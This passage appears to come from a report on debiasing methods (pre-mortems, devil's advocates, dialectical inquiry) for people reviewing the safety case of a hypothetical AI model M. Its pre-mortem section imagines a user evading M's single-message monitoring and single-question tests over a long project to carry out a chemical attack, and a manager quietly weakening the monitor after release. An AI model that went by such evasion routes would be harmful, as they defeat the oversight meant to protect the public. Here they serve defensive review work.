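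Keysor and her colleagues used a smaller plan that affected the participants directly. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university announcing a possible security breach and giving them five days to change their passwords. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. They then imagined that it had failed completely, imagined that it had succeeded completely, or did an unrelated task, and rated their confidence again.

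Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the others. If the exercises made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about one time in forty (p = 0.024). The reported effect size of 0.81 is large by the usual conventions, but estimates from samples this small are imprecise. Only the pre-mortem group differed from the students who did the unrelated task. Imagining success seems to have added little, perhaps because people who read a plan already assume it will work. This fits Koriat and colleagues' general-knowledge experiments, in which writing a reason for one's own answer made almost no difference.

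A second experiment, with 43 students, compared pre-mortems by individuals and by groups. The researchers expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a reviewer who works alone, although a sample of 43 could easily miss a moderate difference. A group might also help in ways other than lowering confidence, because one member can tell the others about a laptop they have never used.

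### Effects on the reasons people find

A safety team will care more about the quality of the reasons. The most useful trial here is Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. The experimenters randomly assigned 51 to the pre-mortem and 50 to brainstorming, in teams of four to six. Each team learned its technique, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and suggest changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

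Collins explains that a panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The panel rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change to the plan for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both ratings. Teams that used the pre-mortem produced significantly more quality risks and better changes.

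The scenario came from a real project whose members had missed several "black swans", meaning rare and potentially catastrophic events that are hard to predict. The pre-mortem teams identified more of these than the brainstorming teams did. This comparison is the closest any of the trials comes to measuring accuracy, because the risks on the panel's list had come true.

The result still rests on one historical case. The 101 participants worked in groups, so the study compared roughly twenty teams, not 101 individuals. A team could also name the right danger along with many wrong ones, and the only safeguard against this was the panel's judgement of plausibility. Gallop reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so it did not do better on everything the study measured.

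Auditors do work closer to a safety reviewer's, since they check an account written by an interested party. Dickinson reports that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) tried the pre-mortem with 111 auditors from one of the "Big Four" accounting firms. Those who used it produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than those who brainstormed. The experiment tested what risks auditors could think of, not whether they could catch fraud in a client's books.

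Brainstorming is a fairly weak comparison for the pre-mortem, because it doesn't tell people to concentrate on failure. In 2017 Madeline Peabody, at Michigan Technological University, compared the pre-mortem with a closer alternative, in which people imagine the worst case. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods produced no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who used the pre-mortem gave more reasons.

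Comparing two of the experiments cannot show whether the pre-mortem helps outsiders more than people who know the plan well, because the experiments also differed in other ways. A more consistent finding was that the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. A team with time for a second exercise might therefore find more by imagining the worst case than by repeating the pre-mortem.

The largest record of pre-mortems in practice comes from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility. EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems held there over almost eight years. Each took about three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, between 11 and 60 per session. Of the 425 risks that later appeared on the projects' formal risk registers, 313 (74%) had come from pre-mortems. Staff found the rest in later activity-by-activity reviews of each project.

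EFCOG concludes that the pre-mortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but the record cannot show this because there was no comparison group of projects that started with another technique. The pre-mortems came first, so they were credited with every obvious risk, including those the later reviews would also have found. The 74% is also a share of only the risks that somebody eventually noticed. The later reviews found serious and minor risks in about the same proportions as the pre-mortems did. Even an organisation with years of practice found a quarter of its registered risks by other means, so the safest lesson is that it should keep its systematic reviews.

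### Effects on what people do

The strongest evidence that a pre-mortem can improve performance comes from another of Peabody's experiments, a field trial in which 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises that required planning. The teams used a short form of the pre-mortem for half the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer. *Premortem light*, which appears to describe the same trial, also reports that the plans were better.

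Every team used both methods, so the result cannot be due to the better teams happening to get the pre-mortem. The experimenters also counted actual mistakes, which few studies of these techniques do. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the cadets could change their plan immediately, carried it out themselves and soon saw whether it worked. M's reviewers can only recommend changes, and a flaw they miss may not show for months.

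A small group of researchers produced much of this evidence. Klein invented the technique and helped run the trial with the influenza plan. Veinott led that trial, supervised Peabody's research and took part in the password experiments. Independent trials therefore carry extra weight, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong. The largest independent trial is less favourable to the technique.

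Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer ran three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. In *Problems with Premortems*, they report that premortems reduced confidence but made people more likely to blame failure on things they could not control. Participants predicted basketball results or the performance of fantasy football teams, set a health goal, or prepared to solve anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, some imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. They could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing the prediction.

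People who had imagined failure were less overconfident, particularly compared with those who had imagined success. But they more often gave reasons such as bad luck or the weather, and less often their own skill or effort, which Gandhi and her colleagues call a self-serving bias. They were also no more likely to take action to improve their results.

Klein could fairly object that this was not a pre-mortem as he describes it. The participants had no team, leader or shared plan, and nobody used the reasons afterwards to change anything. Outside causes were also the right answer in some tasks, since a fan cannot affect a basketball match. The finding that people took no extra action is harder to dismiss. It suggests that imagining a failure does not by itself lead people to prevent it, which makes the last step of Klein's procedure essential. Dickinson describes a study of 187 undergraduates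 by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) in which teams that held pre-mortem meetings did take steps to improve their results, though these students had a whole semester and a group to answer to.

Blaming outside causes is a particular risk for an AI developer. Participants can easily write that M failed because a determined criminal got lucky, or because a rival released something similar first. Either could be true, but neither helps the developer decide what to change. For each such reason, the leader could ask which of the company's own decisions allowed the harm. For example, if the criminal got lucky on the four-hundredth attempt, somebody had decided not to limit attempts. No trial has tested this follow-up question, but it addresses the bias that Gandhi and her colleagues found.

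### Whether lower confidence is better judgement

Several of these trials treat a fall in confidence as a success. But explaining an event makes it seem more likely, as the experiments on hypothetical outcomes showed. Koehler argued in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) that this happens because people temporarily assume that a hypothesis is correct. They then see the problem differently, judge the evidence in light of the assumption and search for information that fits it, so alternatives look weaker than they are. Tešić and Hahn note that people also find some explanations, such as simple ones, easier to believe than others.

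Koehler's argument applies to any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true, as they do in the second step of a pre-mortem. The exercise would then make failure seem more likely for a good plan as well as a bad one. In *Mental Simulation*, Markman and Dyczewski describe the same trade-off more generally, saying that imagining the future helps people find and prepare for obstacles but can also distort their predictions of how likely events are.

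The effect still helps people who start out too confident, and there is good reason to think many do. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) traces some of this overconfidence to the act of deciding, during which people distort new information.

The Brier score shows how overconfident a team must be for a fall in confidence to help. It is the squared error of a probability forecast, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of success and o is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If a share q of similar plans succeeds, then on average a forecast of p scores

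expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

Suppose that a pre-mortem lowers a team's confidence from 90% to 75%.

| Share of such plans that succeed | Expected score at 90% confidence | Expected score at 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The team's forecasts improve if 60% of such plans succeed, because it was overconfident, but get worse if 90% succeed, because its original confidence was right. The formula can also be written as (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the team's confidence and q is the true success rate. The team controls only the first term, the squared distance between the two, so lowering its confidence from 90% to 75% helps when the true rate is below the midpoint, 82.5%, and harms when it is above. A trial that measures only confidence cannot show whether the participants' true success rate was above or below that midpoint.

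The team would gain much more by learning to tell good plans from bad. Suppose the 60% is an average over two equally common kinds of plan, sound ones that succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones that succeed 30%. A team that says 75% for every plan scores 0.26. A team that says 60% for every plan is perfectly calibrated overall but still scores 0.24. A team that recognises the two kinds and says 90% for sound plans and 30% for flawed ones scores 0.15.

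Neither the influenza trial nor the password experiments can show whether a pre-mortem helps people tell a flawed plan from a sound one, because every participant in each trial evaluated the same plan. A better experiment would give some reviewers a sound safety case and others the same case with a serious flaw added. If confidence fell equally in both groups, the exercise would only be making people more cautious. A larger fall among those with the flawed case would mean that they were detecting a problem with it.

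An organisation that only wants its staff to be less overconfident has a quicker option. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. A pre-mortem at Savannah River took a whole team about three hours. That is worth the time if the team finds dangers it would otherwise have missed, as the results with the torpedo plan suggest it can, but not if the team merely becomes more worried.

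Imagining more than one kind of error might reduce the distortion. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a paper on forecasting by language models, includes a pre-mortem prompt in which the model must assume that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong, then explain one future in which it was too high and another in which it was too low. People reviewing M could likewise explain how a released M caused a disaster, then how the company withheld M and later learned that it had been safe. Hirt and Markman similarly reduced the bias from one explanation in their experiments by asking for a second. Nobody appears to have tested whether a two-sided pre-mortem improves people's judgement of safety, and it would probably weaken the certainty of failure that makes Klein's version productive.

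A simpler precaution is to separate the search for reasons from the estimate of risk. The team uses the pre-mortem to list possible reasons for failure, and somebody then checks each one against evidence. Reviewers change their confidence in the safety case only based on the results of those checks. A reason nobody has investigated stays on the list as an open question, however vivid it seemed in the meeting.

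### A pre-mortem for model M

The leader tells the team that M has been public for eight months and has helped someone carry out a chemical attack. Everyone writes for ten minutes. One tester writes that the attacker worked on the project for two months without asking for anything openly dangerous. The tests missed this because each task was a single question, and the monitoring missed it because it examined one message at a time.

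This explanation connects two claims that the safety case treats separately, one about test difficulty and one about monitoring. Suppose the reviewer gives each claim a 2% chance of being false. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If both depend on the assumption that dangerous requests arrive in single messages, they will tend to fail together. At the extreme, where one is false whenever the other is, the chance that both are false rises to 2%, or one in 50. A reviewer who considered the opposite of each claim in turn might have found both weaknesses without noticing that they had the same cause.

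Someone from customer support writes a reason that none of the seven claims covers. Users complained that the monitoring kept blocking harmless chemistry homework, so three months after release a manager made it less sensitive. The monitoring had worked as described in the safety case until then. The team can add a claim about who may alter the safeguards after release and what they must test first.

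Both explanations are still untested. To check the tester's explanation, the developer can run the long projects that the reversed-result question suggested and record how many the monitoring catches. To check the one from customer support, the reviewer can ask to see who has permission to change the monitoring and whether anyone has used that permission. If the monitoring follows whole conversations and any change to it needs two signatures, the reviewer has no reason to be less confident than she was before the meeting.

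## Assigned devil's advocates and people who really disagree

In a pre-mortem, everyone briefly criticises the plan and then goes back to working on it. In devil's advocacy, one person or a small team acts as critic until the group decides. This is assigned dissent, which people voice because their role requires it, whereas genuine dissent comes from people who hold the view.

An assigned critic can make the same argument as a sincere one, but experiments published since 2001 suggest that listeners react differently when they know the speaker is playing a part. However, few of those experiments resemble a safety review, and when everyone in a group agrees, an assigned critic may be the only kind available.

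### How the two procedures work

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The advocate might argue, for example, that all the miracles attributed to a candidate were fraudulent. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The advocate was only one part of a process that could take decades, and the Church abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited a sincere critic instead of assigning one. The writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, argued against her, and the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

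Management researchers usually test a more structured version. Half of a group writes a recommendation and lists the facts and assumptions behind it. The other half looks for everything wrong with the recommendation and presents its criticism. The first half then revises its work, and the cycle of criticism and revision continues until both halves can accept the result. In a simpler version, one member acts as the critic during an ordinary discussion.

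Dialectical inquiry is a related procedure in which the critics must also argue for a full rival plan. They take the main assumptions behind the recommended plan, state a plausible opposite for each, and build the rival plan on those opposites. The whole group then debates both plans, decides which assumptions to accept, and writes a final plan based on them. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, regarded the requirement for a rival plan as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, and suggested that groups might get the same benefits without it.

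Suppose the developer of model M proposes to release it to anyone with an account. A devil's advocate could attack the claim about test difficulty by pointing out that every test task was a single question. A team using dialectical inquiry would start from the opposite assumption, that some users will be more skilled and patient than the testers. The team might then propose giving M to a few hundred vetted laboratories for three months and writing new tests based on how they use it.

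The rival plan lets the board choose an alternative instead of only approving or rejecting the original. But it takes longer to prepare, and a debate between two plans can distract people from a weakness that both share. For example, neither plan for M would be safe if somebody could steal the model.

### Comparisons with groups that had no critic

In the best-known comparison of the procedures, from 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave groups a business strategy problem. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and others discussed the problem until they reached a consensus. Groups using either form of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision.

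*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports the same pattern among middle managers with experience in strategic planning. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than consensus, but group members accepted those decisions less readily. Groups improved with practice, so an organisation shouldn't judge devil's advocacy by its first attempt.

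A group might do well simply because it has good members. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) therefore compared groups with their own members. Groups that used either procedure produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. The experiments it pooled often compared devil's advocacy with an "expert" approach, in which the decision-maker receives a recommendation that nobody opposes. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995) also describes earlier research as finding devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than expert advice without conflict.

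None of these comparisons included a group with a sincere critic. They show that a group or decision-maker with an assigned critic tends to do better than one with no critic. The reason is uncertain, because people who use the full procedure also write down their assumptions, take turns and revise their work, any of which could help without the criticism. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) warns that the structure of the discussion might be responsible for the gains. An organisation that only asks somebody to object at a meeting, rather than using the whole procedure, may therefore leave out the part that helps.

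Researchers have not settled which of the two procedures is better. In the 1986 experiment, groups using dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than those using devil's advocacy. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) found the reverse among 25 groups, but the devil's advocacy groups took longer. Groups of people who scored low on cognitive complexity, roughly the tendency to see a problem from several angles, wrote worse recommendations than the other groups and shared the work less equally.

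In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry produced the best long-term positions and, contrary to earlier experiments, the most satisfied participants. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already questioned how researchers set up dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, because the order in which participants received the material could affect the results. A safety team might as well choose between the two based on how much time it has and whether it has a realistic alternative plan to argue for.

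### The same argument from a believer and from a role-player

Nemeth had doubted devil's advocacy for years. In 1998, she and three graduate students began testing it against genuine dissent. Participants sat at a table in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. Each group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They had eight options, in steps of $75,000, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". An earlier trial had led the researchers to expect everyone to favour a low figure, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

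Each participant then read arguments attributed to the other three people, all of which the experimenters had prepared in advance. Two of these people always agreed with the participant. The third, person B, also agreed in one version of the experiment, but argued for high compensation in the other two, using identical words. In one of those two versions participants understood that this was B's real opinion, and in the other that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

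Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of the case or of someone else's comments. They also recorded whether each person's thinking favoured their own position or considered both sides.

People who thought B was sincere came up with the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. People who thought B was playing a role listed more thoughts in support of their original position, which psychologists call bolstering. They seem to have answered the devil's advocate in their heads and strengthened their own case by doing so. In a safety review, a panel could hear an advocate attack M's tests and leave with more reasons to trust those tests, along with a written record that it had considered the objections.

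One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the role-player really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by varying what participants knew about the dissenter. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter worked for the experimenters and typed the same scripted comments every time. Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could.

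| Had the experimenter asked her to argue? | What participants knew of her real view | Effect on participants' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No | She believed what she argued | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| Yes | Nothing | No significant effect |
| Yes | She believed the opposite | No significant effect |
| Yes | She believed what she argued | No significant effect |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, the dissenter gave the same arguments and everybody knew that she believed them, but her advantage disappeared when the experimenter had asked her to make those arguments. Nemeth reports that the advocate's real beliefs made no difference on any measure, though most people had expected them to matter.

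Both experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not their accuracy. No figure for pain and suffering is objectively correct, and someone who writes more solutions may still choose a bad one. Finding no significant difference among the three kinds of advocate doesn't prove that they are equally useful. Direct replications are hard to find, and Nemeth led both experiments, so it would be unwise to design a whole review process around these results. But they do give an organisation good reason to check how its panel responds to a devil's advocate.

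### Why sincerity might matter

A sincere objection can be evidence even before anyone hears the reason for it. Suppose a reviewer is 98% sure that M's tests are as hard as real use, and a knowledgeable colleague would object to that claim 10% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false (both figures are invented). The objection is then six times as likely if the claim is false, so the reviewer's odds should fall from 49 to 1 to about 8 to 1, or about 89% confidence.

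A devil's advocate objects whether or not the claim is true, so the objection alone should leave someone who is 98% confident in the claim at 98%. Only the content of the argument gives her a reason to change her mind. On this account, people are reasonable to take sincere dissent more seriously than assigned dissent, though the difference should shrink when they can check the argument themselves.

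The management experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation. Participants who knew that the advocate believed what she was saying had the same evidence about her opinion as those who faced the sincere dissenter, but they came up with no more solutions than participants who faced the other advocates.

Nemeth suggests two further reasons. A role-player does not show the courage of someone who volunteers an unpopular view. Listeners also see little point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part, so they engage with the role-player less. Both ideas fit the results, but the experiments cannot separate them, because asking someone to object both removes the courage and makes persuasion seem pointless.

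If real dissenters are more effective than assigned devil's advocates mainly because they show courage, their influence can both help and mislead a safety review. A brave critic can be mistaken, and a panel should give most of its attention to the objections with the best evidence. Nemeth is less worried about this, arguing in *Minority Influence Theory* that dissenters stimulate original thinking even when they are wrong.

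The identical scripts were a strength of these experiments because they showed how the label of devil's advocate affects an audience, but they also meant that the critic did no work of her own. An advocate in a real review could spend a day in M's test logs and find a mistake in how the testers scored the answers, and the mistake would be real even if she was only playing a role. Nemeth's participants had no logs to examine and no way to run another test, so they could do little except compare opinions. Sincerity probably matters less when a panel can check what the critic has found, though nobody appears to have tested this.

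Interviewed by Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says a rule at the investment firm Finchwood Capital is "about as close as you could get" to having an actual dissenter. After the firm has researched a stock and decided to buy it, someone must spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about them. Nemeth cites no trial of the rule. She thinks it works because the writers change their own thinking, so the benefit doesn't depend on how the audience reacts to someone playing a role.

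### Which evidence groups choose to read

In the 2023 registered report, telling individuals to consider the opposite did little to stop them from choosing evidence they would agree with. Researchers in Germany have studied the same problem in groups. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual method. A group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. It then sees one-sentence summaries of further articles, which show whether each article supports or contradicts the decision, and chooses the articles it wants to read.

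In experiments that Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues published in 2000, groups generally preferred articles that supported the option they already favoured. This preference was stronger when more members had favoured the same option before they met. Managers showed the same pattern. Discussion made the bias worse in like-minded groups, which were more one-sided than their members' individual choices would have predicted, but reduced it in groups whose members disagreed.

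*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared genuine and assigned dissent among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three people had privately favoured the same option, while in others two favoured one option and the third favoured another. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate and others did not, so the researchers could see the effect of real disagreement and of the assigned role.

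Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search, though the devil's advocate may also have helped. Differences in confidence helped to explain the gap, presumably because people who have just learned that a colleague disagrees feel less certain and see more reason to read the other side. The result is more relevant to safety reviews than Nemeth's because the participants were working adults who talked to each other without a script, and because choosing what to read is a large part of a reviewer's job.

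An organisation might hope that just announcing a devil's advocate would make a group study the objections in advance. Kerschreiter and colleagues tested a similar idea with groups whose members all agreed. Some groups expected to write an essay justifying their decision, and others expected a written debate in which they would have to rebut arguments against it. Each group could request any of ten articles, five supporting each side.

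The first participants were trainee sergeants at a German naval college, who discussed whether Germany should have a professional army. Their 44 groups requested an average of 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones. Expecting a debate did not make their requests more balanced, but it did for students discussing whether to shorten their time in education by a year. Students who expected to justify their decision requested about 1.5 more supporting than opposing articles, while those who expected a debate requested slightly more opposing ones.

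The two samples differed in several ways, and the researchers suspected that confidence mattered most. A further experiment supported this. Moderately confident groups looked for opposing information when they expected to need it, but highly confident groups favored supporting information whatever they expected. Announcing a devil's advocate would therefore help highly confident groups least, though they need one most. People who read an opposing article to rebut it also may not read it with an open mind.

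### Persisting with a failing plan

A developer that has spent a year on M and postponed its release twice may be tempted to continue because of what it has already spent. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for persisting with a losing course of action or putting even more into it.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. They used the answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. In some groups, one member then played devil's advocate, while the other groups had an unstructured discussion. Every group made several decisions in a row.

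Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, so a group can use both rather than choose between them. The result doesn't explain why the combination worked, but members who already had doubts may have found them easier to press once criticism was an official part of the discussion. If so, an organisation should appoint a devil's advocate even when it knows some reviewers disagree.

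Less escalation is not always an improvement, because a plan that started badly can still be the best one. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether their groups were behaving rationally. A panel that withdrew its support from every delayed model would also be making a mistake.

### Problems with a right answer

Researchers can measure a group's accuracy by giving it a problem with a known solution. One such problem, called a hidden profile, divides the facts among the members so that none of them can find the best answer alone. Safety reviews often have this structure. One person knows how the testers wrote M's tasks, another knows what the monitoring misses, and someone in customer support knows which settings managers like to change.

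In the 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and their co-authors, students chose a pilot for an airline. The best of four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts about each candidate, selected so that the best one looked worse than the rest. The students privately named their favourites, and the researchers used these choices to form groups of three. A comparison group received all the facts.

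| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found some support for Nemeth's claim that dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. Such dissent raised the share of groups choosing the best candidate from 7% to 26%, a gain that was only just statistically significant. Groups did much better when a member already preferred the best candidate. However, the researchers could not assign people to these groups entirely at random, because they had to wait for students who happened to prefer that candidate. Those students may also have been better at the task in other ways.

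Groups whose members disagreed did better mainly because they discussed the case more thoroughly. They mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54% in groups that agreed, and talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members told each other their preferences, found that they all preferred the same candidate, and chose that candidate.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested an assigned critic on a problem of the same type. Groups had to solve a murder mystery with the clues divided among their members, and in some groups one person played devil's advocate. According to Roberto (2012), that person was told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. Groups with a devil's advocate reached better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely.

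This is the best evidence that an assigned critic can improve accuracy. It seems to conflict with Nemeth's results, but the critic's role was different. Nemeth's advocate argued for a fixed position, which gave people something to argue against. Someone who asks "How do we know he was at home?" invites the others to share what they know, which is what the group needs in a hidden profile. An advocate in the review of M would probably do better to ask who wrote the test tasks than to insist that M is dangerous.

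Waddell and colleagues compared their devil's advocate only with free discussion, so their experiment doesn't show whether a sincere critic would have done better still. They also caution that the benefit might be smaller when the facts point more strongly towards the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have compared assigned and genuine dissent on a technical problem with a known answer and documents to check, so applying either set of results to a safety case involves a good deal of guesswork.

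### The social cost of dissent

Criticism can strain relationships even when it is part of the procedure. In the murder-mystery experiment, groups with a devil's advocate had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make the decision harder to carry out, and they recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking. The lower acceptance in Schweiger's experiments is consistent with that warning.

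Acceptance matters in a release decision because other people have to carry the decision out. If a panel delays M for two months of harder tests, it needs the engineers to write those tests properly, and engineers who think they lost to a contrived argument may do the minimum.

People usually defend the assigned role because it protects the critic, but the protection is incomplete. A junior tester who says M isn't ready may worry about her career, whereas a devil's advocate can say that she is only doing what the chair asked. However, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which explores using a program as the critic, cites research showing that the assigned role can still threaten the advocate's acceptance by the group.

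The protection may also make the critic easier to ignore. It works because everybody knows that someone asked the critic to object, and that same knowledge removed the dissenter's influence in Nemeth's management experiment. An organisation that makes dissent safer by making it official may therefore have to work harder to get the panel to take it seriously. It could, for example, require the panel to check each factual objection before voting, so that the critic's standing matters less.

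Sincere critics don't always get a fair hearing either. Officials dismissed the Nimrod airworthiness team, which was both sincere and right. Participants in Nemeth's experiments had to read the dissenter's arguments, whereas managers in a real organisation can stop inviting a dissenter to meetings.

The setting may also affect how unpleasant the conflict feels. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups that worked by computer were more satisfied with the process than groups that met face to face, though equally satisfied with the outcome. Putting objections in writing could therefore make the conflict less unpleasant for everyone, and it also leaves a record.

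### When everyone agrees

The research gives organisations good reason to prefer genuine dissent, but they can't order people to disagree sincerely. Kerschreiter and colleagues note that members of real decision-making groups often think alike, because organisations select similar people and new members adopt the views around them. An AI developer is likely to employ many people who think its models are worth releasing.

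More people may still disagree than say so. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a company's technical staff privately doubt that M's tests are hard enough. A panel of three people chosen at random has only a 27% chance of including a doubter (1 − 0.9³). If the company instead asks 30 people for a private written verdict before any discussion, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one doubter (1 − 0.9³⁰), whom it can then put on the panel. The researchers in the pilot experiment formed their groups similarly, by collecting private preferences first.

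Reviewers need to write down their verdicts privately before they meet, because early agreement is hard to reverse. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90% of the time. That is surely partly because majorities are often right, but a doubter who has written down her view at least can't lose it by waiting to hear the others.

If nobody has doubts, or nobody will admit to them, the company can bring in outside reviewers or appoint a devil's advocate. The advocate is worth having then because the realistic alternative is no criticism, and assigned critics did better than that in the experiments by Schweiger and by Waddell. In *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, Ellerman (2025) goes further and argues for permanent opposition inside organisations, comparing it to opposing lawyers in court and the official opposition in politics.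 His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. He also draws his comparison from well-equipped critics, since a lawyer has weeks to prepare and the right to question witnesses.

Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* warns that colleagues stop listening to someone who always objects, and suggests rotating the role of devil's advocate or appointing two people. But if the role changes hands with every review, the new critic never learns where the last safety case went wrong. Two advocates with overlapping terms would avoid both problems.

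Some people take the role without being asked. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) describes a 26-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed in four studies with 1,481 people. The questionnaire could help an organisation find willing critics, but someone who enjoys arguing is not necessarily good at finding faults. For M, the company would do better to choose a tester who has broken a similar model before and give her several days with the logs.

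Finally, a group has to use the criticism it receives. *Group-level integrative complexity* (2020) reports an experiment with student groups of four, with 12 groups in each condition. Dissent led groups to consider a wider range of views, while recapitulating the discussion helped them combine those views. A panel reviewing M could pause after the advocate speaks and have someone who disagrees with her restate her objection until she accepts the wording. The panel would then at least know whether it had understood her before it started to reply.

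## Whether the techniques help professional risk analysts

Most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers who do not judge risk for a living. Exceptions include the engineers who looked for dangers in the torpedo plan. Professionals might gain less from the techniques than students, because experience has already taught them to look for contrary evidence, or more, because they know enough to think of good objections.

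An organisation can train people in advance, or it can prompt them during the review, for example with a question printed on the form. People who are trained in advance have to remember the lesson when a safety case arrives, which may be months later. *Debiasing Decisions* treats these as separate approaches, since training tries to improve the person and a prompt changes how the decision is presented. The experiments on consider-the-opposite, pre-mortems and devil's advocates mostly tested prompts and procedures used during the task, whereas the best-known recent studies of professionals and future managers tested training. Success with one approach is therefore only indirect evidence that the other works.

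### National risk analysts before and after a training session

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested 71 people who had contributed to a European country's national risk assessment. Governments carry out these assessments every five years to survey dangers such as floods and pandemics. The 71 made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts. They had an average of 18.7 years of work experience but spent only about a quarter of their working hours on risk analysis. The comparison group was 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed usable questionnaires both before and after the training.

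The questionnaires measured how people test a hypothesis, with some questions about national risks and others about unrelated subjects. Some questions followed a card puzzle by Peter Wason. In a version adapted to model M, a reviewer wants to check the rule "if a request mentions a toxin, M refuses it". She has four logs, each labelled with only one fact: the request mentions a toxin, it does not mention one, M refused, or M answered. She should open the log that mentions a toxin and the log in which M answered, because only those could contain a toxin request that M answered. The log in which M refused fits the rule whatever the request was, but it is a tempting choice for someone looking for confirmation.

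Between the two questionnaires, participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and worked together through Carter Racing, a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The training took about 40 minutes.

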